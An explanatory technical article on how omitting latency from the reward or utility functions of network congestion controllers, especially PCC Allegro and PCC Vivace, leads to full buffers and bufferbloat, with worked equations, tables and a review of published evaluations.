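# Omitted objectives such as latency in reward design for learned network and control systems

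## Throughput, loss, delay and reward

An omitted objective is something that a system's users or designers care about but that the system's reward, the formula that scores its behaviour, leaves out or gives almost no weight. Delay, also called latency, is a well-documented example in computer networks. Suppose one person in a house uploads a large folder of videos to a backup service while another is on a video call. The upload runs at the full speed the household pays for and loses almost no data, but the call freezes, the speakers talk over one another and web pages take seconds to open. The connection would still get an excellent score if the reward counted only the upload's speed and data loss.

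Network engineers ran into this problem long before anyone used machine learning to train a network controller. This section starts with the older case because every part of it can be inspected.

### Link, buffer and queue

Computers send data over the Internet in packets, blocks of up to about 1,500 bytes. A packet crosses several links between the house and the backup service, and the slowest link, the bottleneck, limits how much data the whole path can carry per second. When packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can carry them, the surplus waits in a queue in the buffer, which is memory in the modem or router. Every device in the house shares this queue, so a packet from the video call waits behind all the upload packets that arrived earlier. Once the buffer is full, the router discards whatever arrives next.

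Throughput is the amount of data delivered per second. Packet loss is the share of sent packets that never arrive, often because a full buffer discarded them. The base round-trip time is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement when all queues are empty. Queueing delay is the extra time a packet spends waiting in a queue, which equals the data in the queue divided by the link's capacity.

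Take a link of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) with a base round-trip time of 30 milliseconds (ms). To keep the link busy, a sender must have enough data under way to cover the 30 ms before the first acknowledgement returns:

100,000,000 bits per second × 0.030 seconds = 3,000,000 bits = 375 kilobytes (KB)

Engineers call this amount the bandwidth-delay product. With less than 375 KB in flight (sent but not yet acknowledged), the link is idle part of the time. Any data beyond that amount waits in the queue. A full 750 KB buffer (6,000,000 bits) takes 60 ms to drain, so it delays every packet that joins it by 60 ms.

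| Data in flight | Throughput | Data in queue | Round-trip time | Packet loss | Power (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187.5 KB | 50 Mbps | 0 | 30 ms | none | 0.50 |
| 375 KB | 100 Mbps | 0 | 30 ms | none | 1.00 |
| 750 KB | 100 Mbps | 375 KB | 60 ms | none | 0.50 |
| 1,125 KB | 100 Mbps | 750 KB | 90 ms | none until the next extra packet | 0.33 |

Tripling the data in flight from 375 KB to 1,125 KB triples the round-trip time without increasing throughput. The added delay depends as much on link speed as on buffer size. On a 10 Mbps home uplink, the same 750 KB buffer adds 600 ms when full.

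The last column of the table shows power, an old attempt to put throughput and delay into one number. Kleinrock (2018), in *Internet Congestion Control Using the Power Metric*, credits Giessler and colleagues with the original ratio of throughput to response time, and uses a normalised version:

P = ρ ÷ (T / T₀)

Here ρ is the fraction of the link's capacity in use, T is the average time data takes to get through the system, and T₀ is that time when the queues are empty. For a perfectly regular stream, power is highest when the data in flight equals the bandwidth-delay product. This is the basis of Kleinrock's rule to keep the pipe "just full, but no fuller".

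Real traffic is irregular, and packets that arrive close together form queues even on a link with spare capacity. In the textbook model of random arrivals and random service times, T/T₀ = 1/(1 − ρ), so power is ρ(1 − ρ) and peaks at ρ = 0.5. At that point, throughput is half its maximum and average delay is twice its minimum. This trade-off might suit someone on a call, but not someone backing up a disk overnight. Power counts halving the delay the same as doubling the throughput, and there is no mathematical reason that this weighting should suit everyone. It also uses average delay in a steady state, so a short spike that ruins a call hardly changes it. Tsai and Kleinrock (2025) still use power as the goal of their network optimisation.

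### How a loss-based sender fills the buffer

A sender cannot observe the queue directly, so its congestion control algorithm infers the state of the path from acknowledgements and uses that to set how fast it sends. In TCP, the protocol that carries much of the Internet's web and file traffic, the algorithm sets a congestion window, a cap on the data in flight. A loss-based algorithm raises the window as long as packets keep arriving and cuts it when one is lost. On a wired link with a simple buffer, packets are lost mainly when the buffer overflows, so the sender gets its first signal to slow down only after the queue is full.

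CUBIC is the most widely deployed algorithm of this type. Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, the Internet standard of August 2023, report that Linux, Windows and Apple systems all use it by default. After a loss, CUBIC records the window at which the loss happened, W_max, cuts the window to 0.7 of its size, and then lets it grow along a cubic curve:

W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max

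The window is in packets, t is the time in seconds since growth resumed, and C is 0.4. K is the time the curve takes to climb back to W_max, and equals the cube root of (W_max − W₀)/C, where W₀ is the window just after the cut. The curve rises fast at first, flattens near W_max and, if no loss occurs there, steepens again so the sender can find a new limit. The flat stretch is designed to keep the sender near the window that last filled the link for as long as possible.

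On the 100 Mbps link above, with a single upload and packets of 1,500 bytes, the buffer overflows at 750 packets in flight. CUBIC then cuts the window to 525 packets, or 787.5 KB. The link holds 375 KB of that, so the other 412.5 KB stays in the queue, and the queueing delay falls only from 60 ms to 33 ms. The window takes about 8.3 seconds to return to 750 packets, and the queueing delay averages about 53 ms over that time. Because the queue never empties, throughput stays at 100 Mbps throughout.

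Xu and colleagues warn in the standard that CUBIC can fill large buffers faster than its predecessor, Reno, and that it raises the risk of a standing queue. They look to better buffer sizing and queue management to contain that risk.

### Bufferbloat

Bufferbloat is high delay caused by large buffers that senders keep full. The engineer Jim Gettys coined the term, according to ACM Queue. His family had been telling him that the Internet was slow, but the problem usually vanished when he investigated. *Bufferbloat* (Gettys and Nichols, 2012) describes how he finally observed it by logging round-trip times while he copied 20 gigabytes from his house to MIT. The path's base round-trip time was below 10 ms, but it rose to more than 1.2 seconds during the copy. When he paused the transfer to read his email, the delay disappeared almost at once. He realized that he had missed the problem earlier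 because he had stopped the work that was slowing the network in order to investigate.

A packet capture showed 500 KB in flight on a 2 Mbps uplink whose bandwidth-delay product was 2.5 KB, a two-hundredfold excess. The article matches this to a delay of about one second, but the match is loose, since 500 KB takes two seconds to send at 2 Mbps. The trace had the shape of CUBIC. The window levelled off for about five seconds, then climbed again when no packets were lost, and filled the buffer after about ten seconds. Round-trip times were near 1.2 seconds, with spikes to three seconds when the buffer overflowed. After a brief initial burst, the upload held a steady 2 Mbps, which was all the throughput Gettys expected from his provider.

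His house was not unusual. Gettys and Nichols cite a 2007 study of nearly 2,000 cable and DSL (broadband over telephone wires) connections in Europe and North America. It found that upstream queues often exceeded 600 ms on DSL and generally exceeded a second on cable. A 2010 study of 130,000 sessions with the diagnostic tool Netalyzr found oversized buffers in every broadband technology it covered.

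Oversized network buffers arose unintentionally. The early Internet's buffers were too small, so bursts of packets overflowed them, and in 1986 retransmissions clogged a large part of the network until little useful data got through. Engineers responded by adding congestion control to TCP and by asking for buffers of one bandwidth-delay product, conventionally calculated with a round-trip time of 100 ms. John Nagle had already described the dangers of very large buffers in 1985. From 1993, routers could in principle run software that discards a few packets early to warn senders of congestion, but few operators switched it on.

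Once memory became cheap, manufacturers sized buffers for the fastest speed a device might reach and left them the same size at every lower speed. Many Wi-Fi drivers, for example, held 256 packets, which is about 31 ms of data at 100 Mbps and more than three seconds at 1 Mbps. Gettys and Nichols blame a "misguided desire to avoid packet loss" for much of the growth, and *A Survey on Recent Advances in Transport Layer Protocols* (Polese, Chiariotti and colleagues, 2018) likewise traces bufferbloat to designs that put large buffers in front of slow access links to prevent loss. Protocol researchers spent a decade tuning TCP to fill fast long-distance paths. The same algorithms filled buffers just as efficiently when those buffers accounted for a path's apparent capacity.

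The usual tests did not catch the mistake. Filling the buffers of a home connection could take ten seconds, but most consumer speed tests of the time stopped sooner and did not measure delay while the link was busy. A device with a huge buffer did well on throughput and loss. Some engineers objected to the underlying goal early on. In *link between Kelly's control and TCP's AIMD*, a 2005 post to a mailing list on Internet design, the writer compares people who judge a network by how full its wires are to someone who thinks a highway is at its best when the cars move at one mile per hour, an inch apart.

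### What delay does to calls, games and web pages

The usual reference for voice delay is *One-way transmission time* (2003), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The document, which the ITU still lists as in force, advises network planners to keep one-way delay to 400 ms or less. Below 150 ms, most applications will have "essentially transparent interactivity", though delays under 100 ms can still impair highly interactive tasks.

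The 400 ms limit covers only the network, while the 150 ms figure covers the whole path from the speaker's mouth to the listener's ear, including time in the queue. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 25 ms over 5,000 km. Adding the 60 ms queue from the 100 Mbps example leaves 65 ms of the 150 ms for encoding the sound, decoding it and smoothing out irregular packet arrivals, so the call may be fine. The same buffer on a 10 Mbps uplink adds 600 ms, four times the 150 ms figure.

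Other uses tolerate less delay. Gettys and Nichols put the limit at about 50 ms for a typed character to seem to appear instantly and at 30 ms for an object on the screen to feel attached to the hand, while players of competitive games do not want even a 1 ms disadvantage. Web browsing tolerates more, but loading a page takes several exchanges in sequence, and the queue delays each of them. Browsing becomes painful as delays go from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and the lookups that turn a site's name into an address may fail. Gettys and Nichols also say that a link with ten times too much buffer takes a hundred times as long to react to congestion.

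How common this still is depends on the network. *A reality check on AI latency*, a Fierce Network opinion column drawing on Speedtest results, puts the round-trip time on US mobile networks during downloads at 683 ms in the fourth quarter of 2025. This is an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of results) from tests that deliberately saturate the connection, so it describes a busy link, not a typical moment. Delay can be much lower on fixed lines. *Measuring ISP Performance in Broadband America* (Reed and Perigo, 2021) analysed five years of the US regulator's tests and concluded that delay under load on cable, fibre and the download side of DSL would not severely impair the user's experience. Severe bufferbloat affects particular links, which is partly why averages and brief tests miss it.

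Measurements of Internet performance have started to include delay under load. The Internet Society notes that speed tests have defined Internet performance for thirty years, but Ookla (2026), the company behind Speedtest, now counts delay under load among five measures of a mobile network's readiness for AI services. New Zealand's regulator, the Commerce Commission, charts idle delay and delay under load separately in *Measuring Broadband New Zealand* (2026).

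### Learned controllers and their rewards

CUBIC follows a formula that people wrote and others can read, whereas a learned controller follows a rule found by a training procedure, usually reinforcement learning. In each step, the controller receives an observation, such as recent throughput, loss and round-trip times, and takes an action, such as raising the sending rate by 5 per cent. A reward function (also called a utility function) then turns the resulting measurements into a single number, the reward. Over many thousands of trials, in a simulator or on real links, the training procedure adjusts the controller so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely.

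An action can have delayed effects, as when a higher sending rate raises throughput now but overflows a buffer a second later. Training therefore usually aims to maximize a sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Some controllers skip the training phase and learn during the connection. PCC (Performance-oriented Congestion Control), for example, alternates between slightly higher and slightly lower sending rates and moves towards whichever scores better on a utility function of throughput and loss.

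In all these designs, people's wishes can influence the controller only through the reward. No formula over packet measurements captures whether the people in a house can work and talk, so the designer writes the reward in terms of quantities that a program can compute. This written reward is called a proxy reward, to distinguish it from what the designer and the users want. A proxy can fail because it measures an objective badly or gives it the wrong weight. An omitted objective is the extreme case, where the weight is zero or close to it. Unlike a badly measured objective, an omitted one has little or no influence on training, so its value depends on the other reward terms and the network.

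A controller that observes delay can still keep the queue nearly full if its reward omits delay. A rising round-trip time signals that the buffer is about to overflow, and a controller penalised for loss can learn to use that signal just to avoid loss. Training favours a shorter queue for its own sake only if delay is included in the reward or in a constraint on the controller.

An omission can also be harmless for a long time. If the buffer on the 100 Mbps link held 37.5 KB, a full queue would add 3 ms of delay, and no caller would notice whether the reward included delay. With a 750 KB buffer, the same reward allows up to 60 ms of queueing delay on that link and 600 ms on the 10 Mbps uplink.

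## How a reward for throughput and low loss keeps a queue full

PCC, the sender described above that learns during the connection, is a good case for following this step by step. Its designers published the utility function, the learning rule and a proof of the sending rates that competing senders settle at, so anyone can rework the results by hand. Dong, Li and colleagues described the system in a preprint, *PCC* (2014), and in a peer-reviewed version of the same title (2015). They later renamed it PCC Allegro and built a successor, so it is now a historical case.

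PCC's designers wanted to avoid fixed responses to packet loss. CUBIC cuts its window by 30 per cent after a loss, whatever the cause. That makes sense if a buffer overflowed, but if a weak radio signal destroyed the packet, slowing down only wastes capacity. PCC evaluates each sending rate only by the utility it produces, without assuming what caused a loss.

### Testing two rates

PCC divides time into monitor intervals, which usually last about two round trips. It sends at one constant rate throughout an interval. About one round trip later, the acknowledgements show which packets arrived, and the software turns them into a utility value for that rate. The sender then chooses its rates as follows:

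1. It starts at two packets per round trip and doubles the rate in every interval until utility falls. Then it goes back to the previous rate.
2. From its current rate r, it spends four intervals on two trials of r(1 + ε) and two of r(1 − ε), with ε starting at 0.01. If the higher rate gives higher utility in both pairs of trials, the sender adopts it, and likewise for the lower rate. If the pairs disagree, it stays at r and repeats the test with a larger ε, up to 0.05.
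3. Once it has a direction, it keeps going in growing steps of 1 per cent, 2 per cent, 3 per cent and so on. When utility falls, it returns to the last rate that improved matters and starts testing again.

Suppose the sender compares 100 Mbps with 105 Mbps. On a fast path that loses packets at random, both rates lose about the same share of packets, so 105 Mbps delivers more data and has the higher utility. On a 100 Mbps link with a full buffer, the extra 5 Mbps overflows, so 100 Mbps has the higher utility.

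This worked well on unreliable links. On an emulated 100 Mbps path with a 30 ms round trip, Dong and colleagues found that PCC kept more than 95 per cent of the achievable throughput until random loss reached 1 per cent. CUBIC's throughput was already a tenth of PCC's at 0.1 per cent loss.

The same loop can run with any utility function. The software computes throughput, loss, and average round-trip time in every interval, but the default utility function does not use the round-trip time.

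### From 50 per cent loss to 5 per cent

The designers started from a simple utility function:

u = T − xL

Here x is the sending rate, L is the share of packets lost, and T = x(1 − L) is the throughput. Each megabit per second delivered adds one point, and each megabit per second lost subtracts one.

To find out what happens when n senders share a link of capacity C, the designers needed a formula for loss. They used

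L = max(0, 1 − C/S)

where S is the total sending rate. If the senders together stay below capacity, nothing is lost. If they send 125 Mbps into a 100 Mbps link, the link can carry only 80 per cent of it, so L is 0.2.

When S is above C, substituting this into the utility of sender i gives

uᵢ = xᵢ(1 − 2L) = xᵢ(2C/S − 1)

In equilibrium, no sender can raise its utility by changing its own rate while the others keep theirs. The derivative of uᵢ with respect to xᵢ must therefore be zero:

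2C/S − 1 − 2Cxᵢ/S² = 0

All senders have the same utility function, so each sends S/n. Putting that in for xᵢ and solving for S gives

S = 2C(n − 1)/n

With four senders, S is 1.5C and a third of all packets are lost. As n grows, S approaches 2C and the loss rate approaches 50 per cent.

The senders gain nothing from overloading the link. On a 100 Mbps link, four senders at equilibrium each transmit 37.5 Mbps, of which 25 Mbps arrives and 12.5 Mbps is lost, for a utility of 12.5. If each sent 25 Mbps, the same amount would arrive without loss, and each would have a utility of 25. But that arrangement is unstable. A sender that alone increases its rate from 25 to 30 Mbps raises its utility to 27.1, because the other three bear most of the resulting loss.

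Dong and colleagues noticed that loss would approach 50 per cent and changed the function to prevent it. The published version is

u = T × Sigmoid(L − 0.05) − xL

with Sigmoid(y) = 1/(1 + e^(αy)). The sigmoid is a smooth switch, and α sets how abruptly it turns off. With α = 100, it multiplies throughput by 0.99 when there is no loss, by 0.5 at 5 per cent loss and by less than 0.01 at 10 per cent. Past the 5 per cent mark, a sender soon loses nearly all credit for the data it delivers, so loss stays below about 5 per cent.

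*Consistent High Performance and Flexible Congestion Control Architecture* (Dong, 2017) gives the full proof for three or more senders, with α at least 100 and larger for big groups. If the total rate is below C, any sender can speed up without causing loss, so the senders cannot settle there. If the total is above 20C/19, the point where loss reaches 5 per cent, at least one sender gains by slowing down. The only stable state is between C and 20C/19, where all senders have the same rate.

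The equilibrium is therefore fair and has modest loss, but the total rate is still above capacity. Solving both versions for a 100 Mbps link, with α = 100, gives these values:

| Senders | Total rate, simple utility | Loss, simple utility | Total rate, published utility | Loss, published utility | Time to fill 750 KB buffer, published utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133 Mbps | 25% | 100.4 Mbps | 0.4% | 15 s |
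| 4 | 150 Mbps | 33% | 101.1 Mbps | 1.1% | 5.5 s |
| 10 | 180 Mbps | 44% | 102.6 Mbps | 2.5% | 2.3 s |

Even a surplus of 1.1 Mbps eventually fills the buffer. With four senders, the sigmoid cuts loss from 33 per cent to 1.1 per cent and lengthens the time to fill the 750 KB buffer from 0.12 seconds to 5.5 seconds. In both cases, the full queue adds 60 ms to every packet's journey.

PCC's rates fluctuate around equilibrium. Dong proves that a simplified version of the loop keeps each sender within about 2 per cent of it, so the total can dip below capacity for a while, but such dips drain very little of the queue. With a full buffer, the round trip is 90 ms and a monitor interval lasts about 180 ms, so a total rate of 99 Mbps for one interval shortens the queue by less than 2 ms.

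### A model with no queue in it

The loss formula includes the capacity and the sending rates, but not the buffer size, queue length or travel time. Dong assumes a single first-in, first-out queue at the bottleneck but models it only through this formula.

The formula is exact for a link with no buffer, where the router discards surplus packets at once. It is also correct for a link whose buffer stays full. On our 100 Mbps link, queueing delay would be zero with no buffer and 60 ms with a full one, but loss, utility and equilibrium would be the same. The designers could work out the 50 per cent loss on paper because the model included loss. It had no term for delay, so they could not have found the delay by changing the number of senders or α.

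The model also omits the period when a real buffer is filling, during which a sender can exceed the link's capacity without loss. This matters most for a single sender. With one or two senders, the published utility puts the total rate at exactly C, which by itself would leave the queue's length unchanged, but the testing loop pushes the queue towards full.

A single PCC upload on the 100 Mbps link, with an empty queue and a current rate of 100 Mbps, tests 101 and 99 Mbps. At 101 Mbps, the surplus goes into the buffer and every packet eventually arrives. Because the designers define throughput as x(1 − L), the faster test counts as 101 Mbps delivered with no loss. Its utility is 100.3, against 98.3 for the slower test, so the sender speeds up. If feedback were immediate and the rate rose in steps of 1, 2 and 3 per cent and so on, the surplus would fill the 750 KB buffer in about seven intervals,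 or roughly half a second.

Software could instead measure throughput by how fast data arrives at the receiver. Sending rates of 101 and 102 Mbps would then both count as 100 Mbps and have the same utility. The sender would have no incentive to speed up or slow down, and the queue would keep growing at either rate.

The incentive to slow down appears only when the buffer overflows. At that point, sending at 101 Mbps causes 1 per cent loss and yields a utility of 97.2, while 99 Mbps yields 98.3. The sender backs off and the queue shortens by a few milliseconds, which leaves room to exceed capacity again without a penalty. The rate therefore hovers around 100 Mbps while the queue stays close to full. This calculation assumes an ideal link, but it agrees with a later measurement in *PCC Vivace* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2018), where Allegro's queueing delay came close to the maximum that the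 buffer allowed.

CUBIC also leaves a standing queue. *Cocoa* (2019), which proposes a way for routers to adjust their own buffers, defines the standing queue as the shortest queue seen over a period without loss. That part of the queue adds delay but isn't needed to keep the link busy.

By this measure, PCC can do worse than CUBIC. In the earlier example, CUBIC's large cut after each loss brought the standing queue down to 33 ms. PCC makes small corrections around the link's capacity, which keep its throughput steady but would leave nearly all of the 60 ms queue in place on the same link.

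### Two states with nearly the same score

Comparing two states of the link shows the size of the omission. In the first, a single sender transmits at exactly 100 Mbps and the queue is empty. In the second, the 750 KB buffer is full and the sender transmits at 100.1 Mbps, so about one packet in a thousand overflows.

| | Empty queue | Full buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 100 Mbps | 100 Mbps |
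| Packet loss | 0 | 0.1% |
| Simple utility | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Published utility (α = 100) | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Round-trip time | 30 ms | 90 ms |
| Power (best = 1) | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Utility differs by less than 0.2 per cent between the two states, while round-trip time and power differ by a factor of three. The difference in utility comes from the lost packets. If the sender kept the queue one packet short of overflowing and transmitted at exactly 100 Mbps, both states would have the same utility.

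The utility function doesn't limit delay, so the only limit is the size of the router's buffer. If the buffer were 7.5 MB instead of 750 KB, the round-trip time when it is full would be 630 ms, and the utility would still be 99.2.

Emptying the queue would also lower the sender's utility. Sending at 95 Mbps, for example, would drain 750 KB in 1.2 seconds. Utility would be 94.4 during that time and could then return to 99.3 at best, about what it was with the buffer full. The delay for anyone on a call in the same house would fall by 60 ms, but the sender's utility would not reflect this. PCC would not drain the queue even if doing so eventually raised utility slightly, because it compares utilities over a few neighbouring intervals and moves away from a rate that lowers them.

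### What the Internet trial measured

Dong and colleagues got their headline result from tests on the public Internet. For two weeks in December 2013, they sent data from six locations to 85 computers around the world on PlanetLab, a shared research network. The 510 pairs of sender and receiver had bandwidth-delay products ranging from 14.3 KB to 18 MB. For each pair, they ran CUBIC for 100 seconds, waited 500 seconds and then ran PCC for 100 seconds.

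At the median, PCC's average throughput was 5.52 times that of CUBIC, the default algorithm in Linux, and on 41 per cent of the pairs it was more than ten times as high. The designers consider these gains conservative because four of the sending sites had uplinks limited to 100 Mbps. Throughput may be all that matters to someone moving scientific data between continents overnight.

But the comparison measured only average throughput. The article doesn't report buffer sizes on the paths or round-trip times for these transfers, although PCC needed round-trip measurements to run. For the same throughput, the median of 5.52 would be the same whether PCC kept the queues empty or kept a second of data waiting in them. The abstract describes a tenfold improvement in "performance", which in this trial means throughput.

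The loss figures do not show whether PCC was filling queues. In a smaller comparison with SABUL, an algorithm built for fast long-distance transfers, PCC lost an average of 3 per cent of its packets, which is within the limit that the sigmoid sets, and SABUL lost 11 per cent. If PCC's lost packets overflowed from buffers, it was filling queues, but if faulty links dropped them, the queues may have been short. Round-trip times would have helped to distinguish between these causes.

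The laboratory tests had a similar gap. On an emulated 42 Mbps satellite link, the designers tried buffers of up to 1 MB, which could add 190 ms of queueing delay, and compared throughput. On the 100 Mbps link with a 30 ms round trip, they tested buffers only up to 375 KB, one bandwidth-delay product, so the queue could add at most 30 ms. That range excluded deep buffers like those in home modems, where the omission does the most harm.

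The same test supports the best argument in PCC's favour. With a buffer of only 9 KB, PCC reached 90 per cent of the link's capacity, while CUBIC reached 2 per cent and needed 13 times as much buffer space to match PCC. Dong and colleagues concluded that network operators could install small buffers and get low delay without giving up throughput. They are right that small buffers keep delay low, since a full 9 KB buffer adds less than 1 ms at 100 Mbps. But relying on small buffers makes low delay depend on whoever owns the router, and the sender cannot shrink a buffer that is already in someone's modem.

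The evaluation included some tests related to delay. One measured how long PCC took to complete short transfers of 100 KB on a 15 Mbps link. The times were similar to TCP's, except that when the link was 75 per cent busy, the slowest 5 per cent took at least a fifth longer than TCP's. This test measured PCC's effect on its own short transfers, not the effect of a long PCC upload on a call sharing the link. Another experiment did measure delay, but it used a different, delay-sensitive utility function and routers that kept each connection in its own queue.

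The designers knew that delay mattered. They list bufferbloat among TCP's failures in their introduction and call latency "clearly a generally-desirable objective" in their conclusion. But they had no proof that senders whose utility function included a delay term would settle into a stable equilibrium, and no evidence that such a function would perform as well as the default. In later slides for the IETF, the body that sets Internet standards, the PCC team still listed "no analysis of latency-based utility functions" among Allegro's shortcomings.

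## What changed when a delay term was added

PCC's designers did try a utility function that included delay. Dong and colleagues wrote it for interactive traffic:

u = (T × Sigmoid(L − 0.05) × RTT_prev/RTT − xL) ÷ RTT

RTT is the average round-trip time in the current monitor interval, and RTT_prev is the average in the previous one. Dividing by RTT makes the utility behave much like power, which is throughput divided by delay. The ratio RTT_prev/RTT lowers the utility further while delay is rising. On the 100 Mbps link with a 750 KB buffer, this utility, unlike the default one, is three times as high with an empty queue as with a full one.

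The designers tested PCC with the delay term on a 40 Mbps link with a 20 ms round trip and two interactive connections. The router used fair queueing, which gives each connection its own queue and an equal share of the link. For comparison, they ran TCP with fair queueing and CoDel, router software that discards packets when queueing delay stays too high. PCC achieved 55 per cent higher power than this combination, even with a large buffer and no CoDel. Turning CoDel on made no difference to PCC because its queues stayed too short for CoDel to discard any packets.

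Fair queueing made the test easier than a typical home connection would be. When a sender has its own queue, its packets cause all the delay there, and it can shorten that delay by slowing down. In a shared queue, slowing down may only make room for other senders' packets. The designers had no convergence proof for shared queues and left them to future work.

The delay-sensitive version later did poorly on an emulated link whose capacity, round-trip time and random loss changed every five seconds. Figures in Dong and colleagues' article on PCC Vivace imply a median throughput of about 46 Mbps for Allegro with its default utility and 28 Mbps for the delay-sensitive version, which also lost more packets.

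### Vivace's utility function

PCC Vivace, which followed Allegro in 2018, has a new utility function and a new learning rule. The utility function is

u = x^t − b × x × d(RTT)/dT − c × x × L

As before, x is the sending rate (in Mbps) and L is the loss rate. The new quantity, d(RTT)/dT, is how fast the round-trip time is changing. If the round-trip time grows by 50 ms in one second, d(RTT)/dT is 0.05.

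The constant t is 0.9, so each extra Mbps adds slightly less utility than the one before, which the designers' convergence proof requires. The loss weight c is 11.35, which lets a sender tolerate 5 per cent random loss on a 100 Mbps link. The delay weight b is 900 by default, and setting it to zero removes delay from the utility.

Vivace tests rates 5 per cent above and below its current one, for one round trip each. It divides the difference in utility by the difference in rate and changes its rate in proportion to the result. Allegro takes preset steps regardless of the size of the difference in utility. Vivace initially limits each change to 5 per cent and allows larger ones if successive tests keep giving the same direction.

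Take a single sender at 100 Mbps on the 100 Mbps link, with an empty queue. Its faster test, at 105 Mbps, makes the round-trip time grow by 0.05 seconds per second. With b = 0, utility is 65.9 at 105 Mbps and 60.2 at 95 Mbps, so the sender speeds up and starts to fill the buffer. With b = 900, the faster test incurs a penalty of

900 × 105 × 0.05 = 4,725

This is more than 70 times the utility from throughput, so the sender slows down.

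The same term rewards a sender for draining a queue. If the buffer is full and the sender tests a rate of 95 Mbps, the round-trip time shrinks by 0.05 seconds per second, which adds 900 × 95 × 0.05 = 4,275 to the sender's utility. Allegro's default utility function gave the sender a lower utility for draining the queue at 95 Mbps.

### Why Vivace penalises growth in delay

It might seem more natural to penalise delay itself, since that is what people on a call notice. The problem is that a sender has to judge each rate from a single short interval, and the queue at that moment partly reflects earlier rates. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a sender that transmits at twice the link's capacity for one interval and then tries a slightly lower rate. On the 100 Mbps link, with 30 ms intervals and a large buffer, the numbers would be:

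| Sending rate | Queueing delay, start to end | Average queueing delay | d(RTT)/dT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Mbps | 0 to 30 ms | 15 ms | 1.0 |
| 190 Mbps | 30 to 57 ms | 43.5 ms | 0.9 |

Slowing to 190 Mbps was the right decision, but average delay still nearly tripled because the earlier surplus remained in the queue. A penalty on average delay would push the sender back towards 200 Mbps. The growth rate fell from 1.0 to 0.9, so a penalty on growth would favour 190 Mbps.

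The delay term penalizes the sender only while the queue is growing. Once the 750 KB buffer is full, the round-trip time stays at 90 ms and d(RTT)/dT is zero, so the sender receives no latency penalty however long the queue stays full. A single Vivace sender would still leave this state, because testing a lower rate shortens the queue and raises its utility. If other senders refill the queue, testing a lower rate may not have this effect.

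### How large the delay weight has to be

Dong and colleagues state a theorem about n Vivace senders that share a link of capacity C. At the senders' equilibrium, the queue is empty and the round-trip time is at its base value if

b ≥ t × n^(2−t) × C^(t−1)

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, report that the document with the full proofs is inaccessible. The threshold itself can still be worked out in a few lines. If the senders' total rate S is at or above C, the round-trip time grows at the rate S/C − 1. Before any packets are lost, the utility of sender i is

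uᵢ = xᵢ^t − b × xᵢ × (S/C − 1)

Its derivative with respect to xᵢ is

t × xᵢ^(t−1) − b × (S/C − 1) − b × xᵢ/C

When the senders fill the link exactly and share it equally, S = C and xᵢ = C/n. The derivative becomes

t × (C/n)^(t−1) − b/n

If this is zero or less, no sender gains by speeding up and building a queue. Rearranging gives the theorem's condition.

The designers wanted b to be large enough for 1,000 senders on a 1,000 Mbps link. With t = 0.9, that means

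b ≥ 0.9 × 1000^1.1 × 1000^(−0.1) = 0.9 × 1000 = 900

A single sender on a 100 Mbps link needs a weight on delay growth, b, of only about 0.57. The default b is nearly 1,600 times that.

The theorem describes senders at fixed rates, but real Vivace senders constantly test higher and lower ones. Dong and colleagues ran up to about 40 of them on a shared link with 8 Mbps of capacity per sender. Packet loss grew with the number of senders even with b = 900, although the theorem requires only about 29 for 40 senders on 320 Mbps. The theorem predicts that the queue stays empty, so it should not have overflowed. The designers suggest that measurement noise and constant testing may explain the difference.

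### The same sender with and without the delay term

Dong and colleagues measured the delay term's effect by setting its coefficient, b, to zero and leaving the rest of Vivace unchanged. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about an omitted objective than a comparison of Vivace with Allegro or CUBIC, which differ from Vivace in many other ways.

The experiments used an emulated 100 Mbps link with a 30 ms round trip and buffers of different sizes. The measure for each size was the 95th percentile of the delay that the sender added to its own packets (95 per cent of measurements were at or below this value), divided by the largest delay that the buffer could add.

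| | b = 0 | b = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay as a share of the maximum | about 100% | about 3% or less with a 750 KB buffer |
| Added delay with a 750 KB buffer | about 60 ms | under 2 ms |
| Buffer needed to exceed 90 Mbps | 7.5 KB | 7.5 KB |

Without the delay term, Vivace kept the buffer almost full, as Allegro and CUBIC did. With the term, the added delay stayed below 2 ms at every buffer size. So a sender on this link could avoid nearly all queueing delay and still use most of the capacity.

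The term also reduced packet loss. With b = 900, a buffer of 13.5 KB was enough to keep loss below 0.5 per cent. With b = 0, loss fell at first as the buffer grew but then rose again, because the sender filled the larger buffer. This lengthened the round trip, so the sender reacted more slowly when the buffer overflowed. Leaving delay out of the utility made low loss harder to achieve, even though the utility included loss.

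On the link with changing conditions, raising b from 0 to 900 reduced median throughput from 49 Mbps to about 46 Mbps, or roughly 6 per cent, and median loss from 4.9 to 3.3 per cent. Allegro's delay-sensitive utility had reduced its throughput by about 39 per cent in the same test, so the reduction in throughput depended heavily on how the designers included delay and on the learning rule.

Later tests were less favourable to Vivace. Mazilu and colleagues changed the capacity and base round-trip time every ten seconds, but let the round-trip time reach 200 ms instead of 100 ms. Vivace did much worse than CUBIC, partly because longer round trips slow its rate tests.

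Pantheon (2020), a platform for testing congestion control, ran both versions of PCC five times from an Amazon data centre in California to Stanford. Allegro averaged 651 Mbps with a 95th-percentile delay of 33 ms, while Vivace averaged 272 Mbps with 18 ms. These figures don't isolate the effect of the delay term because the two versions also use different learning rules. Lower delay was possible on this path without losing as much throughput, since another algorithm in the same test, Indigo-MusesT, reached 578 Mbps with a delay of 12 ms.

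### Mobile networks and noisy delay readings

Round-trip times also vary for reasons unrelated to congestion. To reduce the effect of this noise, Vivace fits a straight line through the round-trip times in each interval and treats a slope smaller than 0.01 as zero. Over a 30 ms interval, a slope of 0.01 is a change of 0.3 ms.

With b = 900, noise that gets past this filter can easily outweigh the rest of the utility. At 10 Mbps, throughput contributes 7.9 to the utility, while a slope of 0.01 subtracts 90, compared with only 0.2 when b = 2.

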